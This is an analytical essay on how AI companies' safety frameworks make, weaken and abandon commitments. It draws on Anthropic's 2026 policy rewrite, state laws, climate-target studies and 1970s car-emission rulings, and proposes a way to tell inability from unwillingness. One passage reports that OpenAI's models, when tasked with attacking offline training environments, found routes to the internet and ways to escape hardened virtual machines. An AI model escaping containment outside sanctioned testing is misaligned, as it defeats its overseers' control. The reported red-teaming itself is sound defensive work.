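### Anthropic's options in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic no longer believed it should commit to pausing alone. Williams and Freund describe three things it could have done. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused when it lacked adequate safeguards, and so fallen behind other developers. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and introduced other measures to compensate. Williams and Freund prefer this last option, which is roughly what Anthropic did.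 They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow.

Karnofsky also considered writing the new policy but keeping it in reserve until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against this partly because staff would have been working from two incompatible plans. He also thought it would show other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Waiting would have been less honest too, because Anthropic would have kept publishing a commitment it had already prepared to abandon.

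Williams and Freund make a good case that candour was the best choice available in 2026, but this does not show that the original commitment was honest. Candour also had drawbacks, which they acknowledge. The old commitment had made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, and some people trust the company less since it dropped that commitment.

A company can also be candid about its limits and still make firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals, or to getting its board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A company largely controls these things, so it can promise them without guessing what governments, chip makers or competitors will do.

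### Implied confidence

A framework can mislead people without making a false promise. In a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that the companies wrote as if their tests would detect dangerous abilities and their safeguards would work, although neither was certain.

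To show this, they quoted sentences from the frameworks and added the missing qualifications in braces. Where Google DeepMind referred to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose", because the company could only act on its own assessment and might miss a dangerous model. An SL5 promise often needs a similar qualification, so that "SL5 will be in place" becomes "SL5 will be in place if someone has worked out how to provide it by then".

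Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, including the total risk they expect to cause, how reliable they think their safeguards are, and how much remaining risk they would accept. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. For a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, a company could publish the probability that it will be ready in time. Readers would then know how confident the company was and could later compare its forecasts with what happened.

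Such numbers would often be guesses. Collman and colleagues accept this, but reply that outsiders can criticise a published guess. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and they suspect that companies avoid publishing numbers because honest ones would look unacceptable. Readers can reject this pessimism and still agree that the frameworks expressed too much confidence.

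The criticism also applies less well to some current documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed, and Anthropic's risk reports now assess the overall danger from its models. Missing qualifications are only weak evidence of dishonesty. A policy with "we believe" in every sentence would be almost unreadable, and a developer can reasonably explain its doubts once, provided readers will see them.

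### What the law adds

False statements about safety frameworks can now also be illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or followed their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

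New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

California's exemption fits the SL5 cases fairly well. A developer that knew SL5 could not be ready would struggle to show good faith. One that was confident without any evidence might have acted in good faith but could fail the reasonableness test. One that openly described its doubts would probably not have misled anyone. The prohibition's application to promises is less clear, since a promise concerns the future and may not be false when made. A court could ask what the promise implied about the developer's intentions at the time. California's general law on deceit already treats a promise made without any intention of performing it as a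 form of deceit.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that flatly promised SL5 and failed to deliver it could face a penalty even if the promise was sincere. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to call SL5 a goal, which would often make the framework more accurate, or to leave it out, which would make the framework less informative.

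A company can avoid this choice by publishing two documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets a company limit the legal document to measures it is sure it can carry out and put its more ambitious aims in the voluntary one. Anthropic may have separated the documents to avoid liability, or it may have wanted one that followed the structure of the law. Either way, any large developer with ambitious safety goals now has a reason to separate them.

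Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework does not let a company lie in the policy, because California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk covers both. The separation does make the voluntary aims harder to enforce, since a company that misses one has not necessarily broken the law. Graders need to read both documents and record which one contains each safeguard. Otherwise, they might conclude that the company has no plans beyond its current safeguards, or assume that the state can enforce everything in the voluntary policy.

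## Do unreachable promises lead to later weakening?

A developer can make an unreachable promise in good faith and still do harm if abandoning it later weakens other commitments too. Critics of ambitious frameworks expect this to happen in four steps. First, the company becomes reluctant to admit that a model has crossed the threshold, because it cannot supply the required safeguard. Second, it rewrites the rule as the threshold approaches. Third, competitors use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Fourth, people trust later promises from any developer less.

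Whether unreachable promises cause later weakening is hard to test because companies also weaken promises they could easily have kept. On the evidence so far, an unreachable safeguard probably makes weakening more likely, mainly because it turns a stop rule into a promise to pause for years. The evidence that companies become reluctant to keep such promises and rewrite them is stronger than the evidence for effects on competitors and trust.

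### Pressure on the risk assessment

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so somebody has to make a judgement, and the consequences can influence it. Let c be the chance, in the assessors' view, that the model has crossed. Let H be the harm that declaring this would prevent if it is true, and D the cost to the company of declaring it. A company that weighs these against each other will declare the threshold crossed only if

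c × H > D.

If the safeguard is almost ready, D is small. When D is one fifth of H, the company declares once c passes 20%, and when D is four fifths of H, it waits until c passes 80%. If the safeguard is out of reach and the framework has a stop rule, declaring could mean pausing for several years, and D may be larger than H. The company would then not declare, however strong the evidence. This can happen without anyone lying, because assessors can keep asking for more tests.

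Holden Karnofsky describes something close to this at Anthropic before the 2026 rewrite. Staff knew that declaring a model over the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research could do the company extreme damage, because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky also saw little public benefit in such a declaration, so in his view D was large and H was small. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

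Karnofsky is not neutral, but his admission that risk assessments have come under pressure is more believable because companies rarely volunteer this. His assurance about the calls themselves deserves less weight because outsiders cannot check it.

Anthropic's public decisions are consistent with his account. It applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when they were ready, but gave itself the benefit of the doubt on a research threshold in February 2026. Its November 2026 declaration about a doubling in the pace of AI progress came only after the policy was rewritten. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had used the same doubling to define its highest research threshold, so declaring it under that policy could have forced a pause.

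These decisions are weak evidence because other things changed too. Models improved a great deal between February and November, and evidence about weapons differs from evidence about research. Anthropic might have made the same three decisions without any pressure.

OpenAI's Astra is a partial counterexample. OpenAI rated the model Critical even though this meant delays. But the company had not committed in advance to any safeguard that would take longer than a few weeks, so D was much smaller than it would be for SL5.

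### Rewriting the rule

A company has to do little to keep a promise while its threshold is distant, so it has little reason to revise the promise until the threshold is close. By then, its engineers also know much more about what the safeguard would involve. The company may therefore revise the promise to escape an expensive obligation, to correct it using better information, or both.

The timing of Anthropic's rewrite may partly reflect a slow internal process. The rewrite came two weeks after the company had struggled to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which makes it look like an escape from its commitments. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year and wishes it had happened much faster.

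The content of the changes is more informative, because companies that were only learning from experience should sometimes make their expensive commitments stricter. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found some improvements. Anthropic had promised a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation and internal use of models, and Meta had added provisions on loss of control. These changes mostly concern what companies examine and report. Over the same period, all three weakened their commitments to pause, and pausing could cost them far more.

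Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's planned rewrite also came as a model neared a threshold. The company could use the rewrite to add the Critical safeguards that its framework lacked, so it is not necessarily a retreat. OpenAI has also kept strengthening its protections. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines.

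### Excuses for competitors

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and many used its policy as a model. If Anthropic describes its old commitments as unrealistic, the others can drop theirs without adding the risk reports and roadmap that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

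Escape clauses could make the problem worse. Suppose two developers each promise strong safeguards unless the other fails to match them. If one weakens its safeguards, the other may do the same without breaking its promise. One unreachable safeguard could therefore release a whole group of companies from promises that most could have kept.

OpenAI's version of the clause has limits that should slow such a chain. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models only if doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers.

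There is little evidence that Anthropic's rewrite has caused other companies to weaken their commitments. OpenAI adopted its escape clause in April 2025, ten months before the rewrite, although Anthropic had broadened its own clause six months before OpenAI acted. Google DeepMind and Meta published their latest frameworks in April 2026, soon after the rewrite, but either company may have already weakened its pause commitments in an earlier version. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe gave both companies another reason to revise. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, although it could have cited Anthropic's example to justify continuing.

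### Trust in later promises

Some people say they trust Anthropic less since the rewrite. Williams and Freund think this could reasonably make readers doubt its new commitments too, and that the company can rebuild trust only by carrying them out. One reviewer in the July 2026 Index went further, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Other audiences seem less bothered. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework in that Index. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump published a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories include every company the institute had just criticised for weakening its pause commitments. The White House may have trusted the companies, or may have preferred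 voluntary promises to regulation.

Trusting companies' promises too much may be the bigger danger for a grader. If broken promises do not reduce the credit companies get for new ones, companies have little to lose by making promises they cannot keep.

### The retreat reported in July 2026

On 7 July, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a new third-party review whose finding and date match the Future of Life Institute's Index. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. It also found that all four had reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

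If unreachable safeguards were the main cause of later weakening, we would expect most of the abandoned promises to have been infeasible. The table sorts them by how hard they would have been to keep.

| Developer | What changed | How hard it was to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced its commitment to pause whenever it lacked the required safeguards with narrower commitments that depend on competitors | Feasible but very costly, because the missing safeguards might have taken years |
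| OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' models | Feasible, at an unknown cost |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework | Feasible, at an unknown cost |
| Meta | Weakened its pause commitments | Feasible, at an unknown cost |
| All four | Reversed bans on military use | Feasible, at the cost of government contracts |

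None of these promises was strictly infeasible, because a company can always stop training a model or decline a military contract. An unreachable safeguard could still have contributed to the weakening by making a pause much longer, and Anthropic says this was part of its reasoning. For the other three companies, the public evidence does not show whether a missing safeguard contributed. It also does not show which promises required a major sacrifice and which were merely inconvenient, because that depends on what each company expected to lose.

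Keeping the military bans required no new technology, but four companies dropped them anyway, so developers clearly abandon reachable promises too. However, Anthropic kept narrower limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. A company can evidently keep a promise that only requires it to refuse, even when it loses business by doing so.

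The review establishes that several leading developers have weakened their pause commitments, but it was not designed to find out why. Its claims about individual frameworks come largely from single reviewers judging changes in wording, and it came out before OpenAI slowed Astra.

### What happened to climate targets due in 2020

Only a few AI developers have published frameworks, and they watch one another closely, so their histories are not independent. Corporate climate targets offer a much larger sample. Jiang and colleagues studied emissions targets due in 2020 and found that more than three times as many companies silently dropped their targets as openly failed to meet them.

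The researchers used companies' reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures. They kept targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions of the relevant type. They counted a target as dropped if the company last reported on it before 2021 and had not yet met it. They excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP, since a takeover or other outside event could explain that.

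The results partly support the claim that companies abandon promises when they expect to miss them. Companies that dropped their targets had more often been behind schedule in earlier years than companies that met them. Only 15% of the companies that dropped their targets did so in 2020, so most had stopped reporting on them before the deadline, and the pandemic cannot explain much of the pattern.

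Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the financial statements of the airline Finnair did not mention its target for that year. Finnair had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A reader who saw only the new targets might have thought Finnair was becoming more ambitious.

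Jiang and colleagues found no association between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed, and concluded that overly demanding goals were unlikely to explain the failures. However, some companies with very demanding targets may have dropped them before they could fail. In industries with above-average emissions, where cuts are often technically difficult, 34% of companies dropped their targets, compared with 25% elsewhere. Energy companies dropped theirs at the highest rate, about 39%, but only two of them reported a failure.

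Few of these targets were unreachable in the way SL5 may be. On average they called for a cut of about 24%, and most companies met them. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies treat difficult promises than about how they treat impossible ones.

Its findings on disclosure may matter more for AI. Where the law required environmental disclosure, 34% of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22% where it did not. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies under more pressure to succeed lose less by quietly dropping a target than by missing it. Another is that companies in less regulated countries report their successes less accurately.

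Companies generally faced no penalty for missing their targets, except that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to those that had missed unambitious ones. MSCI may have been harsher on companies that failed at something easy, which is roughly what a grader trying to punish unwillingness would want. But the researchers ran many tests, so the result could also be chance.

They also found that companies setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance. They suggest these companies had seen others miss targets without consequences, and made promises they may not have intended to keep. If the same happens in AI, one company's broken promise would lead others to make promises they may not intend to keep, and a grader comparing only the texts would miss this.

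The sample has its own biases. Companies reported their own progress. Those with 2020 targets were also larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, so an average company might have done worse.

### Other causes of weakening

Competition alone explains much of the retreat. A pause puts a company at a disadvantage if rivals keep going, whether or not the missing safeguard can be built. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down in 2026, neither committed to moving first.

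Competition and unreachability can both contribute to weakening, however. A company would have to stop until it had the missing safeguard, and it would lose more each month if its competitors were close. A developer with no close rivals could wait years for SL5, and even one with many rivals could pause for two weeks to improve its monitoring. Weakening is most likely when the delay is long and competitors are close, as Anthropic expected at its higher levels.

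Politics also matters, because the government action Anthropic had hoped for did not come. Karnofsky says this had long been clear by 2026 and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws in the policy. But the flaw that troubled him most, a commitment to stop even if other developers did not, would have mattered much less if the law had made them stop too. Political pressure and the prospect of government contracts may also explain the reversals on military use better than anything in a safety framework.

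Weak enforcement makes later weakening easier. Under the state laws that require frameworks, including one in Illinois, developers may change theirs if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that cannot supply a promised safeguard can therefore remove the promise before its models reach the relevant threshold. California also penalises companies for not following their published frameworks, which may encourage them to remove such promises early, much as disclosure rules may have encouraged companies to drop climate targets.

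Isolating the effect of unreachability would require comparing reachable and unreachable promises made by similar companies under similar pressure. Anthropic's policy allows a crude version of this comparison, in which reachable promises fared better but were still sometimes weakened. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, which it had managed to build, and turned SL4 into a recommendation. But it also narrowed what ASL-3 covered and extended the interval between its tests, when it could have left both unchanged.

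### Would a modest promise have achieved more?

A company that retreats from an ambitious promise may do more than one that keeps an easy promise. If one company promises to cut emissions by 30% and manages 20%, while another promises 10% and delivers it, the first has missed its target but cut twice as much. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in emissions cuts between companies that dropped their targets and companies that met them. A dropped target is so poor evidence that a company made no effort, although some of the companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a stricter one.

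The comparison is harder for Anthropic because nobody knows what it would have done under a different policy. The jailbreak defences that Karnofsky credits to the old policy were part of ASL-3, which proved achievable. He thinks the leaders' public support for that goal mattered much more than the threat of a pause. If he is right, a policy that promised ASL-3 and only recommended SL4 would have produced much the same safeguards, and Anthropic would have had fewer promises to retreat from in 2026.

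However, the old commitment gave critics a clear standard to hold Anthropic to, and the company had to explain publicly why it was abandoning that commitment. If Anthropic had promised only what it expected to deliver, it could have continued without SL4 and without having to explain why.

Companies also fall behind on modest promises, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its work on isolated networks. Outsiders could follow that delay from start to finish, but they could never have followed a delay in the ASL-4 safeguards, because those were undefined.

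## How can a grader tell inability from unwillingness?

A company that misses or drops a promised safeguard has an incentive to say that nobody could have delivered it. This is sometimes true, so a grader who always rejects the explanation will punish companies that did everything they could, but always accepting it would excuse companies that never tried. Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's work to judge directly whether it could have delivered the safeguard, so they need a definition of inability that does not depend on the company's word, and some idea of what evidence would count.

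### Won't and can't

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Estlund (2011) considers a similar problem, whether a theory of justice is mistaken if people are too selfish ever to live up to it. He grants that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but argues that being unwilling to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. On his definition, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. In his example, Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will never try to help her, but he is still able to help because he would probably succeed if he tried.

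The words "tend to" exclude luck. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody can do it on demand. Similarly, a company that has never lost its weights to a foreign government has not shown that it could stop one, because perhaps none has made a determined attempt.

Estlund also considers people who cannot bring themselves to act. Plato wanted parents to hand their infants over to the community permanently, and many parents who accepted his reasons still couldn't bring themselves to do it. Estlund argues that this does not cancel a duty, because a failure of will is itself open to moral criticism. For example, some men cannot stand to be in a business meeting with a woman, but that doesn't excuse them from treating women fairly. If a developer's executives could never bring themselves to delay a launch, that is a fact about their motivation, and a grader should not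 record it as an inability.

Most safeguards are neither clearly possible nor clearly impossible, so a grader also needs a measure with degrees. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) provides one, and *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes it in full. On this account, an outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of physics, which nobody can breach in any circumstances. Otherwise, the more likely the agent is to succeed if they try, the more feasible the outcome is. Soft constraints, such as a shortage of money or trained people, make success less likely but not impossible.

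SL5, RAND's highest level of security for model weights, violates no law of physics, so its feasibility is a matter of degree and can change over time. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible in principle from what is feasible with present knowledge and resources. Space flight, for instance, was always physically possible, but nobody in the early twentieth century knew how to achieve it.

Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects to Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's approach because assuming an attempt overlooks whatever prevents people from making one. Silva (2019) defends the approach against this kind of criticism. A grader can accept both sides' main point by estimating the chance of an attempt separately. A security team might be able to build an isolated network but never start because the board refuses to pay for it. Readers of the company's framework need to know about the refusal,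 even though it isn't evidence that the network is too hard to build.

Estlund's position is compatible with this. He says a proposal for actual institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave, and in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) he limits his argument to principles of justice. A safety framework is a practical proposal. People rely on it to predict what protection a model will have, so they need to know what the developer will probably do as well as what it could do.

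### A formula for delivery

The chance that a company delivers a safeguard on time is therefore roughly

P(delivery) = P(serious attempt) × P(success given a serious attempt).

This leaves out the chance that a company gets the safeguard without trying, for example because a cloud provider starts selling it, but for SL5 that chance is too small to matter.

A grader should decide what counts as a serious attempt before looking at the company's record. At a minimum, the company should start early enough to allow for the slowest part of the work, provide the money and staff that outside specialists consider adequate, and continue when the work becomes inconvenient. The definition also has to state how fast the company will keep developing its models during this work. Unless noted, the estimates below assume its current pace.

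Suppose Company A has promised SL5. It probably means to try, but even a serious attempt would almost certainly miss the deadline. Company B has promised ordinary controls that make weights hard to copy. Any competent security team could install them, but the company's managers have shown no interest.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success given a serious attempt | 0.05 | 0.9 |
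| Chance of delivery | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Chance of delivery if the company were certain to try | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Chance of delivery if every serious attempt succeeded | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Both promises will probably fail, and a grader who looked only at the chance of delivery would rank Company B slightly higher. But the companies need different remedies. Public pressure that made Company A certain to try would raise its chance of delivery by only two percentage points, compared with 81 points for Company B. Company A needs research, help from government, a later deadline or a slower pace of development. A technical breakthrough would barely raise Company B's chance of delivery.

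The same numbers indicate how much a grader can infer from a failure. If a is the chance of a serious attempt and s is the chance that such an attempt succeeds, the probability that a company which failed had not seriously tried is

(1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × s).

For Company A this is 0.4 ÷ 0.97, or about 41%. For Company B it is 0.9 ÷ 0.91, or about 99%. A missed deadline is therefore strong evidence of unwillingness when the safeguard was easy, but very weak evidence about effort when the safeguard was close to impossible. A grader can still criticise Company A if it did not try, but more effort would hardly have changed the result.

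In practice, inability and unwillingness affect each other. Karnofsky noticed that urgency at Anthropic disappeared when staff thought a target was hopeless. A company that never tries also learns little about how hard the work is, so its opinion that a safeguard is impossible deserves less weight than that of a company that has tried and failed.

### The 1970 test for car makers

US law once had to separate inability from unwillingness for an entire industry. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) is named for this strategy, in which a regulator sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet.

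Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". Car makers could apply for a single one-year suspension of the limits. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant it only if he made four findings, which the federal appeals court in Washington set out in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973):

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
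- The company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply on time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

The good-faith condition concerns whether a company tried, and the conditions on technology concern how likely an attempt was to succeed. A company had to satisfy all of them, so it could not excuse a lack of effort by pointing out that the problem was hard, or rely on effort alone if the technology was ready.

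In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the applications of five manufacturers. By then only one test car had met the limits, and none had done so over the required 50,000 miles, so his staff had to predict how cars would perform. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising kind of catalyst, so the staff took the emissions of its engines and calculated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Ford cars would remove.

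The court sent the decision back in February 1973. It held that the companies, which had the data, first had to show that they could not comply, and that their test results did so. The EPA then had to show that its more optimistic prediction rested on a reliable method, and the court had serious doubts about several of the agency's assumptions. The court did not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had not yet made findings on good faith and the public interest.

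Ruckelshaus granted the suspension that April. His reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). By then the technology was much closer to meeting the limits. Of six General Motors cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits at the end and two came close. His staff estimated with high confidence that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. The industry as a whole could meet them on at least 66%, which he did not consider enough to satisfy demand.

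He worried most about production. The industry would have had to fit catalysts to about ten million cars in one year with no experience of mass-producing catalysts, and a serious fault could have stopped assembly lines across the country. He therefore set weaker limits for 1975 that most cars could meet without catalysts. For California, about a tenth of the market, he set stricter limits that would require catalysts on new passenger cars. The companies couldn't do everything on time, so he required the part they could do.

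### What happened to the limits

Manufacturers fitted catalysts to most 1975 cars. According to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, the industry met the interim limits by the mid-1970s. The final limits took much longer because Congress and the EPA postponed them several times. In June 1975 the White House announced that President Ford was asking Congress to keep the current limits until 1981 (*Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). One reason, according to a White House (1975) background note, was evidence that catalytic converters produced sulfuric acid in amounts that could endanger public health.

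Congress amended the law again in 1977. The original limit on unburned fuel took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the limit on carbon monoxide with 1981 models, six years late. By then most manufacturers were installing more advanced converters that also reduced nitrogen oxides.

The whole industry probably could not have met the original deadline, but companies did develop the technology. Nobody can say exactly how much of the progress was due to the law, but before 1970 a government minister complained to Congress that emission control tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. The comparison is imperfect because a car maker that missed the limits could not legally sell its cars, while an AI developer that misses a voluntary goal can carry on.

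### What a grader can observe

The EPA's car hearings between 1972 and 1975 worked partly because they forced the disclosure of information about emission control. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a 1969 legal settlement had barred car makers from sharing research on the subject, so outsiders and the companies themselves knew little about the industry's overall progress. A grader of safety frameworks can't subpoena anyone, but can look for the same kinds of evidence. GovAI's feasibility criterion already includes several of them, but doesn't separate inability from unwillingness.

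| Evidence | Suggests inability | Suggests unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Similar to what peers spend or specialists recommend | Far below both, even after allowing for the company's size |
| Staffing | Qualified people have the time and authority to do the work | Posts stay empty, or managers move staff to products |
| Prototypes | Serious ones failed for reasons that outsiders can examine | The company built none, or dropped a promising one to save money |
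| Independent experts | They doubt that anyone could deliver on time | They think existing methods are sufficient |
| Peers | Nobody in a similar position has done it | A similar company has done it |

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Chrysler's spending, for example, is hard to interpret. According to the decision printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works, the company spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors. This was partly because it was smaller, but it still spent only about a third as much per dollar of sales. But relative to market share, it spent about the same as American Motors, and Ruckelshaus allowed that small companies might be less able to pay for research.

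Chrysler's decisions looked worse than its budget. Minutes from early 1972 showed that a member of its emissions committee had twice objected that its efforts were too scattered. That September, Chrysler chose a catalyst supplier whose product it had never tested in a vehicle. All its vehicle durability tests of that type of catalyst had used another supplier's product, with good results. Ruckelshaus found that the price difference, about $5 per car, was a dominant influence. Chrysler gave technical reasons, some of which he thought had merit, but he concluded that it had sacrificed some technical progress to save money. An AI developer's choice between a proven security product and a slightly cheaper one could be just as informative, if outsiders ever learned of it.

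Failed prototypes can show that a company tried, but somebody has to check that they failed. Car makers reported many catalyst failures in 1973. When the EPA's staff examined the data, they found that physical damage often made little difference to performance. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the unburned fuel and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Chrysler's test routine also stressed engines so much that their parts had failed about ten times as often as in normal use. An AI developer could similarly test an unusually awkward version of a secure network, then report that a secure network made research impossible.

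Independent experts are most useful when they have no stake in the answer, or when their answer goes against their interests. Ruckelshaus was inclined to discount the car makers' warnings about production because they wanted a delay. He took them more seriously after two companies that made catalysts or their parts, and would lose sales if there were a delay, said much the same. By the same reasoning, a grader should take notice if a firm that sells high-security data centres says it could not build one in time for a developer's next model.

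A peer's success shows that something is possible, but not necessarily that others can do it by the deadline. Honda had built an engine that easily met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, but Ruckelshaus thought other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories to produce it. He criticised them for not looking into such engines sooner, though he admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight.

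If no peer has succeeded, the whole industry may be unable or unwilling to do it. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled the case. Even without a conspiracy, if AI developers are racing each other, it's possible that none will try SL5, and each can then point out that nobody has achieved it.

### Who has to prove what

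Much of this evidence is private, so it matters who has the burden of proof. The D.C. Circuit divided that burden sensibly. A company that says it could not deliver a safeguard should have to show what it tried and what went wrong, because it holds the records. A grader who replies that the company could have succeeded should then have to explain why, with more than general suspicion. If the company shows nothing, the grader can say that the company has not established its inability, which is a weaker claim than saying it was unwilling.

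A company that published every weakness in its defences would help attackers. It could instead show the evidence to an independent auditor, who would publish only a conclusion.

Graders should be more careful about copying how the court and Ruckelshaus weighed the risk of error. The court favoured suspension partly because it expected a one-year delay to do relatively little environmental harm, while a wrong refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. Ruckelshaus accepted Chrysler's good faith only "with serious reservations", and mainly because the opposite finding could have forced the company to close in 1975. A poor grade does not close a company, so a grader can report that a company probably did not try, and say how confident they are, on evidence too weak to justify a shutdown.

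Timing also affects fairness. The court worried about Ford, which it thought was ahead of General Motors on the most effective technology. If the EPA had relaxed the limits at the last minute for whichever company was furthest behind, Ford would already have paid to meet the stricter standard, and its cars might have performed worse than its competitors'. The law reduced this risk by accepting applications for relief from January 1972, well before the 1975 models went into production. Graders could likewise give more credit to a claim of inability that a developer makes as soon as its engineers have doubts than to one it makes when the model is finished.

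### Applying the test to SL5

SL5 is almost certainly out of reach for a model that arrives in early 2027, because even the task force working on a standard hopes to make it available only in 2028 or 2029.

For a model that arrives in 2029, the chance of success is much higher and depends heavily on what the developer does now. If a company waits until 2028 to order hardware and look for a site, it will truthfully be able to say in 2029 that it could not have finished in time, but that will be because it was unwilling to start in 2026. A grader should therefore judge the attempt from the day the company made the promise.

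Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has the same weakness. He has a duty to accept and write a book review, but if he accepts, he will put it off forever. Many philosophers conclude that he ought not to accept, since the journal would do better to ask someone else. He is still at fault for not being someone who would write it. Likewise, a developer that knows it will not do the early work for SL5 should not promise SL5, because others will rely on the promise. But leaving out the promise would not excuse the developer from doing the work.

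There is little evidence about the attempts themselves. Anthropic has prototyped its workflows under extreme security, which is more than a company with no interest in the goal would do, but no leading developer publishes enough about its security budget for a useful comparison.

SL3 is a clearer test of willingness than SL5 because companies can largely install its measures themselves, such as tighter limits on which staff and software can reach the weights. If the press reports that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are right, any remaining gap is better evidence of their priorities than their lack of SL5. A grader would still need to know how recently each company started work on these measures, and which ones it lacks, before treating the gap as proof of unwillingness.

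### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its word for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over that period.

The goal may well have been out of reach, since nobody knew how to solve the problem and OpenAI said that it might not succeed. But OpenAI had already secured the computing power, so it could hand over a fifth of it without any invention, government permission or cooperation from competitors. Doing so would have left less for products and other research, which a company making such a pledge has presumably considered.

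OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year and moved its remaining members to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%.

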